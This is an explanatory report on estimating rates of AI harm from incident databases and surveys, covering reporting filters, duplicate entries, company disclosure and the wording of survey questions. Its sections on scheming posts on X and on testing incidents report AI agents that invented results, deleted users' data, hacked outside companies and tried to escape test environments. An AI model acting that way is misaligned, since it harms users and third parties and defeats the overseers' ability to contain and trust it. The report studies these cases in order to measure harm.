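# Estimating real rates of AI harm from surveys and voluntary incident reports

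## What would count as a real rate of AI harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people when, for example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, a fraudster clones a relative's voice, or a welfare agency's software wrongly stops a payment. No authority keeps a full register of such events. Most public figures on how often they happen come either from incident databases, which volunteers and software fill largely from the news, or from surveys that ask people what has happened to them. Estimating a real rate of harm means using these sources to estimate how many harms actually occurred, then dividing by how much people use AI. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with the side effects of medicines, and criminologists with crimes that victims don't report.

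Surveys and incident reports seem to disagree widely. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive to which anyone can submit a case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total to that point. Yet in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents from late 2024, 67% said they had experienced some form of harm a few times. Across the UK's adult population, that would be well over 30 million people.

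Both figures can be right, because they count different things. The UK researchers asked about false information, financial fraud, deepfakes (synthetic images or clips, usually of real people) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate that "may have been AI-generated". A yes could mean that someone lost money to fraud or that they briefly saw a fake video. For each of the four categories, at least 20% of respondents did not know whether AI had made what they saw. An AIID record describes a specific event that someone has written about publicly. If five million people watch one deepfake of a politician, all of them could truthfully answer yes to the survey, but the AIID's editors may open only one record.

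### Incidents, exposure and rates

Here, an AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot meets this condition, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) requires actual harm for an incident and classifies a merely potential danger as an "AI hazard". The event in which the worker cut the power could therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) differs again, defining a hazard as a condition of the system and a near miss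 as an event. Wei and Heim found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI incident is.

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure over a stated period. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations held, miles driven or people targeted. For example, civil aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. A count of deaths would show a much smaller improvement because people now fly much more.

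Surveys usually measure what epidemiologists call prevalence, the share of people who have a condition now or have ever had it, rather than incidence, the new cases in a period. The difference matters for judging whether harm is increasing. Suppose voice-clone fraud catches 2% of a population each year, at random. After ten years, about 18% of people will have fallen for it at least once, although the yearly risk stayed at 2%. If the fraud then stopped, the same 18% would still report having fallen for it.

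The last term is reporting probability, the chance that a harm that occurred appears in a given source. A fatal robotaxi crash and an unfair credit score have very different chances of reaching the same database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six successive filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on, and then the database must pick up the record and have a scope that covers the harm. If each filter let through half of what reached it, fewer than 2% of harms would reach the database.

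### One harm, four counts

Among chatbot users who are thinking of self-harm, the number of cases of harm ranges from millions to a handful, depending on whether one counts bad replies, distressed users, injuries, or injuries that the chatbot caused.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found no public source for that number, so they calculated it from other figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that share to an estimate of all US chatbot users, then multiplied by a failure rate inferred from OpenAI's tests: roughly 60% of replies until July 2025, 20% in August and September,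 and 8% from October. The result was about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These totals are probably on the high side, since OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations. The team also assumed that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users.

A count of distressed users measures exposure rather than harm. ChatGPT had around 850 million weekly users by December 2025, and 0.15% of that is nearly 1.3 million people worldwide in a week. Most of them were presumably already distressed when they started the conversation, and the count includes people whom the chatbot answered well. Adding up the weekly counts would not give a yearly number of people, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

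Counting only injuries reduces the number to single digits. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID records for 2024, both suicides, and six for 2025 that concerned an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general commentary, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The four million bad replies are almost entirely absent from these records, and under the AIID's rules most of them should be. Atherton and McGregor treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an "issue" or a product error unless concrete harm follows.

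Even within one database, records can cover very different numbers of harms. The same team had a language model estimate how many harms the matching AIID records contained. For 2025, it estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms from 12 records. Almost all of these came from two records, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms.

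Another possible count includes only injuries that the chatbot caused. To decide what to file, AIID editors sensibly ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they rely on what a news story or lawsuit alleges and do not determine whether the allegations are true. Among the more than a million people a week who show signs of suicidal intent, some will hurt themselves whatever the chatbot writes. A causal count therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened to the same people, or to similar ones, if they had never opened the chatbot. Neither the databases nor OpenAI's percentage can provide that comparison. A chatbot may also talk some users out of self-harm, and a full analysis would have to subtract any harm avoided.

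### How harms turn into reports

Whichever harm one chooses to count, the number of entries in a database obeys a simple identity:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability + false or duplicate entries

A rising count can come from a change in any of the four terms on the right. In the invented example below, three of them change at once, and the fourth, false entries, stays at zero.

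| | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per 100,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Harms | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Reports | 2 | 6 | × 3 |

Reports triple even though each use becomes half as dangerous, and someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell. The same two and six reports would appear if use had stayed at 10 million, reporting had stayed at 2%, and the harm rate had tripled to 3 per 100,000. The second period would then have 300 harms instead of 150. Two duplicate entries in the second period would turn the tripling into a quadrupling. Chance also matters with numbers this small. If the expected number of reports had been the same in both periods, six or more of the eight reports across both periods would still fall in the second about one time in seven.

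Whether the table shows AI getting safer also depends on the denominator. Suppose the same two million people account for all the uses, five each in the first period and fifteen each in the second. Each use has become safer, but a person's chance of coming to harm has risen from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 13,000. An engineer comparing two versions of a product will want the rate per use, and a health ministry will want the rate per person, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is getting safer.

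### Where the figures come from

The AIID opened in 2020. Anyone may submit a document, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a qualifying event. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, the count McGregor gave a US government workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Several reports often concern the same event, and the database had 1,460 separate incidents at about that time.

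The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By mid-2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. On AIM's front page, the OECD calls it a monitor of "media discourse" and says that incidents have shrunk as a share of all AI news.

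A third collection, AIAAIC (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. AIAAIC's public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites reports of disputes about a system's secrecy as well as cases of demonstrable harm, so the collection's total was never meant to be a count of harms.

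All three collections give the left-hand side of the identity, with some incidents missing and others entered twice. Population surveys bypass the reporting step by asking a sample of people directly, so they reach victims whom no journalist wrote about. Their questions can be as broad as the UK one or much narrower. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, reports that AI was involved in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse. This is a share of cases, so getting a rate requires multiplying it by how common the abuse is.

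Complaint registers depend on victims coming forward. For example, the *AI Harms Register* (2026), run by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, invites people to describe harm they have suffered. Its introduction blames AI for suicides and for the violation of women and children, which will make some people more likely to report than others. Company data are the rarest kind and in one respect the best, because a provider's logs contain the exposure data that every outside source lacks. But outsiders see only what the company decides to publish, such as OpenAI's 0.15% figure.

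### Who needs a rate

Some uses of incident data don't require a rate. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat failure can learn from one well-documented case, and Wei and Heim list this kind of safety learning among the main purposes of incident reporting. They also list testing safeguards and pricing insurance, which require rates rather than counts alone. An insurer has to know how many claims to expect per policy, and a company that has retrained its chatbot has to compare failures per conversation before and after the retraining.

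Separating exposure from harm rate helps a regulator choose a remedy. If harm is growing only because more people use a system, limits on deployment or access may help most. If each use is becoming more dangerous, the regulator has to find out what has changed in the system or its setting. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed or corresponded with 42 AI risk and safety professionals in early 2026, who said they could use estimates of exposure and harm rates in government research, in advocacy, to justify spending on AI governance, and to update the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a questionnaire with 44 respondents, 90% called the project's aims "needed" or "greatly needed", and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. Support is probably weaker elsewhere, because 29 of the 44 had already taken part in the consultations.

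People still compare companies and years by their incident totals. Atherton and McGregor warn against using totals from their own database to compare safety unless researchers can also say how much people used each system and which harms the database tends to miss.

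## How much do AI incident databases miss, and what do they overcount?

Public databases miss most AI harms and list some of the rest several times. These two errors have different causes, so the same database can greatly undercount one type of harm and overcount another.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that databases will almost never record. In a country where English isn't the main language, a bank's scoring model marks applicants down for living in the wrong postcode. Suppose it turns down a shopkeeper who would have repaid the loan. Someone has to detect the harm, but the shopkeeper sees only a refusal and can't compare it with the decision on a similar applicant two streets away. Someone then has to attribute the harm to AI, but the bank's letter may cite "lending policy" without mentioning software. There must be a record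 of the decision, and it must be kept after the bank replaces the model. Whoever has the record must disclose it to a journalist, a court or a regulator, but a single refused loan rarely justifies hiring a lawyer. If an article does appear, a volunteer or a news feed has to pick it up, whatever language it is in. Even then, the database's editors may decide the case is out of scope because a statistical pattern across postcodes is not an event.

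A fatal robotaxi crash passes the same filters easily. Police attend the scene, the operator has sensor logs, a regulator investigates, and reporters know that nobody was driving. The table below gives invented pass rates for the two harms.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 30% |
| Attribution to AI | 98% | 10% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
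| Disclosure | 95% | 5% |
| Capture by the database | 95% | 50% |
| Within scope | 100% | 80% |
| All six | 88% | 0.03% |

Each percentage applies only to the harms that passed the filter above it, so the losses multiply. Out of 100 crashes and 10,000 unfair refusals, the database would hold 88 crashes and three refusals, and a reader might well conclude that robotaxis are the bigger problem. Better editing would hardly help, because nearly all the refusals are lost before anyone writes an article. Even if the database captured and accepted every published case, it would hold only seven or eight of the 10,000 refusals.

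Mengesha and colleagues rank harms by how likely they are to get through the filters, though they don't quantify the filters. Sudden, shocking harms plainly caused by AI are the most likely to get through, especially if the victim speaks English, has money and complains in public. The chance is moderate for discrimination cases that go through the courts, incidents that turn up in academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet. Slow harms spread thinly over many people are the least likely to get through.

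Even within one kind of system, incident databases are more likely to record dramatic harms than routine ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baltimore-area high school where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. A detector that only made staff search the wrong bags every week would probably never appear in a database, though it could affect many more children.

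### Who fills the databases

The AIID relies on a small group of people to submit incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them (84%), an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. The AIID understands from its correspondence with contributors that most of them happen to come across an article and send it in. Some also run keyword alerts and searches, or use translation software to follow cases in other languages.

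A typical case is in the AIID because a journalist wrote about it and a volunteer saw the article. The person harmed usually has no part in the submission. The totals also depend on the volunteers' interests, languages and free time. If a busy contributor sets up an alert for deepfake scams, the number recorded will go up even if the scams are no more common. Another category may shrink because a contributor took a new job.

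The OECD's AIM, which software compiles from news reports, held about six times as many incidents as the AIID in mid-2026, but the ratio varies widely by topic. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 child-related incidents, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. AIM therefore supplied 24 times as many of these cases as the AIID. The AIID may hold more than 47, because the team removed duplicates and counted each shared case under only one database, but there is still no single factor for converting AIID counts into AIM counts.

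In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM collections as they stood in early September 2026. They counted 9,001 separate incidents since the start of 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 found only in AIM. They dropped AIM entries that described no actual harm or in which AI had played no part. They told the language models that sorted the records to keep two records apart when in doubt, since a leftover duplicate seemed a smaller error than an erased incident. The total therefore probably still includes some duplicates.

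Entries also come late. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a database lists for an incident with the date the harm began. Where both were known, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was longer than 485 days. The most recent year in any of these databases is therefore incomplete, and its total will keep growing for a year or more.

### How one event becomes several entries

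AIM groups articles into events within a rolling four-day window, and it may record a later article about the same event as a new incident. News coverage of a serious harm often continues for much longer than four days. Suppose a teenager dies in March after months of conversations with a chatbot, the parents sue in August, and the company settles the following January. AIM could count this one death as three incidents, one of them in the year after the death.

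AIM also includes what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern rather than a particular event, such as the tendency of chatbots to answer badly when users mention suicide. AIM's automatic sorting often fails to distinguish these articles from reports of a single case, though a reader usually can.

The team's work on chatbots and self-harm gives some idea of the scale. They downloaded AIM's entries for US incidents in which a chatbot or content generator had led to death, injury or psychological harm, then used a language model to select those that matched their question. It selected eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

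Human editors at the AIID catch most duplicates, but a single entry may cover a group of events. Of the 12 AIID records that matched the same question for 2025, six described individuals, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave testers bad answers, and three were composite narratives. Two of the composites accounted for most of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. If an editor had rejected those two, the estimate would have fallen by several orders of magnitude without any change in how chatbots behaved.

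### What companies disclose

Companies could fill many of the gaps, because they hold the complaints and logs and employ the engineers who understand the failures. In the US, listed companies must also tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Allmendinger and colleagues searched those filings for 1,901 known AI incidents, each involving a company that had filed reports both before and after it. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Allmendinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla, who found specific disclosure for 1.3% of the incidents they traced.

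General warnings are more common. For half of the incidents, companies had at some point mentioned that type of risk in their filings, even if only in a phrase as broad as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed." Disclosure also varies by type of harm. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, which owns Google, had already warned investors about harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or after. Across the sample, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures and 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people share.

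It can be unclear whether a company omitted an AI incident or a database overcounted one. In December 2018, 24 Amazon workers in New Jersey went to hospital after a machine punctured a can of bear repellent in a warehouse. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. But the official investigation, as quoted in the incident record, blamed only "an automated machine", which may not have used AI.

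The 1.7% is also a poor guide to how often companies report AI harm. All 1,901 incidents were already public, and companies may have reported some of them to safety regulators or customers rather than investors. An accident can matter a great deal to the people hurt and still be too small to matter to shareholders of a company as large as Amazon, and Allmendinger and colleagues don't treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law. Their study started from the databases, so it can't reveal incidents that the databases lack. It does show that investor filings would add very little to them. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which is not registered, accounts for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse, nobody has identified an organisation that supplied or deployed the AI and could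 report the incident.

Companies have a legal reason not to publish detailed accounts of what went wrong, since these can become evidence for anyone who sues (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 further lawsuits pending. McGregor, who founded the AIID, says that many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents. Those records rarely reach outside databases.

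### Misbehaviour posted on X

Users sometimes publish evidence themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts showing AI systems that acted against their users' wishes or hid what they were doing. They focused mainly on scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert.

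A keyword search found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts reached the threshold of five. After the team grouped posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

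According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of the 698 cases. Part of the difference arises because the AIID requires at least a near harm, and in many of the cases a coding assistant ignored an instruction or invented a result without doing lasting damage. Other cases clearly involved a loss. One assistant deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and another wiped a user's drive, including years of photographs. These would probably qualify for the AIID, but somebody has to submit them, and most submissions start from a news article.

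The count of 698 could also be too high. Of these, 516 scored exactly five, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Users can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary software error for deceit. The scoring model can also make mistakes, and if it wrongly passed just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 that passed would be errors. The team tested the model on 52 posts and found that it agreed with two human reviewers' joint verdict slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other, but 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.2%.

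Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, since many people never post about such behaviour and professional developers often may not. That could be true even if a good share of the 698 incidents they counted turned out to be false. They also found that monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. They can't tell how much of the rise in incidents came from worse behaviour, wider use of AI agents, or users getting better at documenting what they saw.

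### Incidents that developers found later

Some serious incidents in 2026 went unreported at first because nobody noticed them when they happened. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intrusions had gone undetected and that the announcement came just over a week after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. OpenAI's system had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

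Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of its cybersecurity testing for cases where its models had broken into real-world systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, which had raised the total from three cases to four by 9 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and that Anthropic notified everyone affected. Break-ins of this kind were probably rare outside those tests, provided that the search could recognise them.

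Even the figure of four depends on what is counted. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four test runs, so counting runs would give at least seven. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

Outside testers found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The article covered cases from two testing organisations in July, in which models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was by then investigating further escapes by its own models, according to a Reuters story that Axios' *Humans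 are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites.

A much larger number followed on 26 September, when Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total includes both failed and successful attempts to get round safeguards, and some of the incidents come from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Mills' sources knew of no real-world harm from most of these incidents.

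Far fewer cases are known to have affected outsiders. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's four cases and the testers' successful attempts, Mills mentions a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online. Mills also reports attempts to hack other sites, including some US government sites, but does not say that any succeeded.

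Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, calls the large figure a "toll", a word people normally use for casualties. But the post raises a fair question about the incidents that did cause harm, because Mills says only that "most" did not and gives no number for the rest.

A total like this also depends on how much a company tests. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs that Anthropic had set up so that the task could not be solved without escaping. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A developer that doubled its testing would find roughly twice as many escape attempts by the same model.

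### Is a database count a lower bound?

Mengesha and colleagues call database counts a "hard lower bound", reasoning that true harm can't be less than what people have already recorded. This would hold if every entry were a separate and genuine case. But duplicates and composite narratives add surplus entries, so the count is below the true number of harms only if the database has missed more harms than it has surplus entries.

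When a harm is well hidden, a database can easily undercount it even while listing each known case many times. AIM's 77 self-harm entries cover only three cases, or about 26 entries per case. If AIM caught fewer than one in 26 of the real cases, which is quite plausible for self-harm, the true number was still above 77. But anyone who uses 77 as a minimum is relying on a guess about how much AIM misses.

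Raw counts are least reliable as a minimum for the highly visible harms that databases cover best, because duplicate entries can push the count above the true total. If a database captures 90 of 100 fatal robotaxi crashes and one in five of its entries is a duplicate, it will hold about 112 entries for 100 crashes.

Removing duplicates doesn't settle whether AI caused the harm. The AIID accepts allegations, and the coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues likewise count a harm that someone alleges in a lawsuit or complaint. The AIID's six individual records for 2025 alone show that people had publicly alleged at least six such cases, but not that any of the six people would have been unharmed without the chatbot. Someone would have to examine each case to determine that.

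The AIID's figure of 10,014 is even less reliable as a minimum, because it comes partly from OpenAI's statement about users at risk. The question was about bad answers, and many of those users may have received good ones.

So far, it has made little practical difference whether a database count is a true minimum. In the simulation that Mengesha and colleagues use to compare years, no harm estimate can fall below the database figure, but even a minimum of 110,025 is tiny next to their estimate of 4 million bad conversations in 2025. Overcounting would matter for a harm whose database count was close to the best estimate, because the inflated minimum could then exclude the true value. In an appendix, they claim more cautiously that even a database with some overcounting is "likely to represent a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm". This is easier to defend, since most harms are so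 badly under-recorded.

The two databases together list at least six publicly alleged individual cases linking chatbots to self-harm in 2025, or as many as nine if none of AIM's three is among the AIID's six. This count is a minimum, and the databases don't show how much higher the true number could be. The overlap between the lists might help estimate how many cases both missed, a method known as capture-recapture, but the method works best when the lists are independent, and the AIID and AIM draw on much of the same news.

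## What do people report when surveys ask about AI harm?

The share of adults who report AI harm ranges from about 1% to 67% across published surveys. Most of that spread comes from the questions, which ask about anything from seeing false information to appearing in a fake nude image. Surveys also differ in whom they ask and how far back they ask about. Surveys don't depend on news coverage, but they count only victims who know what happened and are alive, old enough and willing to answer.

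### Scams, deepfakes and false information

The UK survey in which 67% reported harm drew its sample more carefully than most. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran it with The Alan Turing Institute, using a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, the institutes invited 5,650 members of a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited by inviting people at random, and 62% took part. Interviewers telephoned 222 people who were offline or preferred to answer by phone. The institutes then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

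False information was the most common of the four types of harm in the survey, reported by 61% of respondents, followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or clips (58%), and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). Some 67% said they had encountered some form of harm a few times, and 39% said many times. These groups must overlap because they total more than 100%. For example, someone may have seen deepfakes many times and scams only a few times.

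The institutes use "experienced", "encountered" and "exposure" interchangeably, although the difference is large for deepfakes. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 85% had encountered a deepfake, but probably only a small fraction of them were the person depicted.

The 58% for fraud is even harder to interpret, because it may include people who merely deleted a suspicious text message. The institutes' description of their question also mentions no time limit, so nobody can convert the 58% into a yearly rate. A usable rate of AI fraud would require asking people about money they lost to fraud in the past 12 months and why they think AI was involved.

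The 67% figure is therefore a good estimate of the share of people who believe they have come across suspect content online. Careful sampling makes that estimate more accurate, but doesn't make it an estimate of how many people were harmed.

### AI-generated sexual images

A survey led by RMIT University in Melbourne asked adults in Australia, Britain and the US about one specific harm, intimate image abuse involving AI. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% of the more than 7,200 respondents reported that, since they turned 18, someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. The figure for Australia was 7.7%. Across the three countries, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse.

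The study builds on earlier ones that used the same international dataset, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). One of those, Henry, Beard and Given's *'It's still abuse'* (2026), examined the attitudes of 7,231 respondents. Respondents in another reported whether they had created, shared or threatened to share such images. According to Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026), the sample was about 2,400 people per country from the online panels of Sago, a market research company. People generally volunteer for such panels, so their chance of selection is unknown. Researchers can weight volunteers to match the population's age and sex, but the volunteers may still spend more time online than other people, with more opportunity for this kind of abuse.

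The 7% is probably closer to the US figure than to an average of the three countries. In the study of perpetrators, 3.2% overall admitted to at least one of the three acts, but the national figures were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. A simple average would be 4.1%, but 3.2% makes sense if the researchers weighted each country by population, which gives the US about three-quarters of the total. They may well have combined the victims' answers the same way.

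Google paid for the research, and RMIT University's project web page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, also lists Google's Trust & Safety Research team as a collaborator. Google has a commercial interest in the result because it makes AI image tools and its search engine can lead people to abusive images. That interest would seem to favour a low figure, but the reported figure of one adult in 15 is not low.

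### Why more men than women?

If these countries have equal numbers of men and women, the percentages imply that nearly three in four self-reported victims are men. This is surprising because earlier research suggested that sexual deepfakes mostly harm women.

The gap could be real. Hedrih reports that among people in the same survey who admitted sharing sexual deepfakes, 56% had shared images of men and 41% images of women. This lends some support to the victims' answers, but it isn't independent evidence. Only about 3% of the sample admitted to any of the acts, and careless respondents could have distorted both results.

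The question may also count incidents that men often regard as trivial. In an earlier survey of image-based abuse of all kinds, men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. One Australian man said, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." An AI-made nude shared around a barracks as a joke meets the RMIT definition if the man in it had not agreed. In the newer survey, almost 87% of victims, or about 6% of all respondents, reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported more fear for their safety and more damage to their health than men did.

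The figures for women may understate the harm for other reasons. Some women may be too ashamed to report the abuse, and others may avoid it by keeping photographs offline. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that such avoidance explains a similar gap in its own survey, where men also reported more online harm. If so, the survey doesn't count part of the harm to women, because giving up a public life online is itself a harm.

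Some of the gap between men and women probably comes from trivial incidents, since the two groups describe the effects so differently. Counting only people who feared for their safety or became ill would narrow the gap and might reverse it.

### One survey, three answers

The earlier survey shows how much depends on a few words. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) draws on answers from 16,693 adults in ten countries. The polling company YouGov surveyed at least 1,600 of its panel members in each country in May and June 2023, using quotas and weights to match each population by age, sex and region. Google funded this project too, according to the RMIT University staff profile of Nicola Henry, who led both surveys. Umbach works at Google.

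Across the ten countries, 8.0% of respondents said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered their face or body without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way. The rate was 9.4% among men and 6.6% among women.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 2.2% of the same people had been victims of "deepfake pornography" in any form. Just 1.2% said someone had created a deepfake of them, compared with 8.0% who reported a digitally altered image.

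Part of the difference is real, because someone can paste a face onto a naked body with ordinary photo-editing software. The term "deepfake pornography" probably also contributes. The researchers found that public awareness of deepfake pornography was still low in 2023, and a victim who has never heard the word "deepfake" may answer no. Some people may also leave out still images because they think of pornography as videos of sexual acts.

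The 7% in the newer survey can't be soundly compared with either the 2.2% or the 8.0%, because only Australia and the US appear in both surveys, the panels came from different companies, and the newer question combines creation, sharing and threats. Anyone who makes the comparison anyway can present the 7% as a tripling in a few years or as a slight fall, depending on which earlier figure they choose.

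The 7% is the share of people who have ever suffered the abuse, so it can't provide a yearly rate either, and someone who suffered it five times counts once. Consumers began making sexual deepfakes in late 2017, so a 60-year-old's answer covers roughly the years since then, while the answer of someone who has just turned 18 may cover only a few weeks.

### Feeling manipulated by a chatbot

Elon University surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,505 US adults from 14 to 18 May 2026 (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). Of the 1,163 who used chatbots based on large language models, 22% said they had felt manipulated.

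The answer records whether users felt manipulated, so the survey can count people who weren't manipulated and miss people who were. A user may feel manipulated by a chatbot that flattered them and then mentioned a paid subscription, although they bought nothing and believed nothing false. Another user may have changed their vote after a month of slanted answers without noticing the influence, and the survey would miss the most skillful manipulation for the same reason.

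Users were much less likely to say that AI had made them worse at something. While 8% said their critical thinking had worsened with AI use, 42% said it had improved. For self-confidence, 7% reported a decline and 37% an improvement. People aren't reliable judges of their own critical thinking, but these answers suggest that most of the 22% didn't think the experience had done them lasting damage. In the same survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, though it isn't obvious whether to count that as a harm.

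A survey of this size also can't measure the rarest and most serious harms. A harm would have to affect about one user in 1,200 for us to expect even one case among 1,163 users. If a chatbot drove one user in 100,000 into a psychotic episode, that would be thousands of people worldwide, but a survey like this would almost certainly find none of them.

### 185 accounts of harm

Researchers studying such cases usually have to rely on people to report them. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed them at King's College London. They removed duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 185. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners,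 friends and others.

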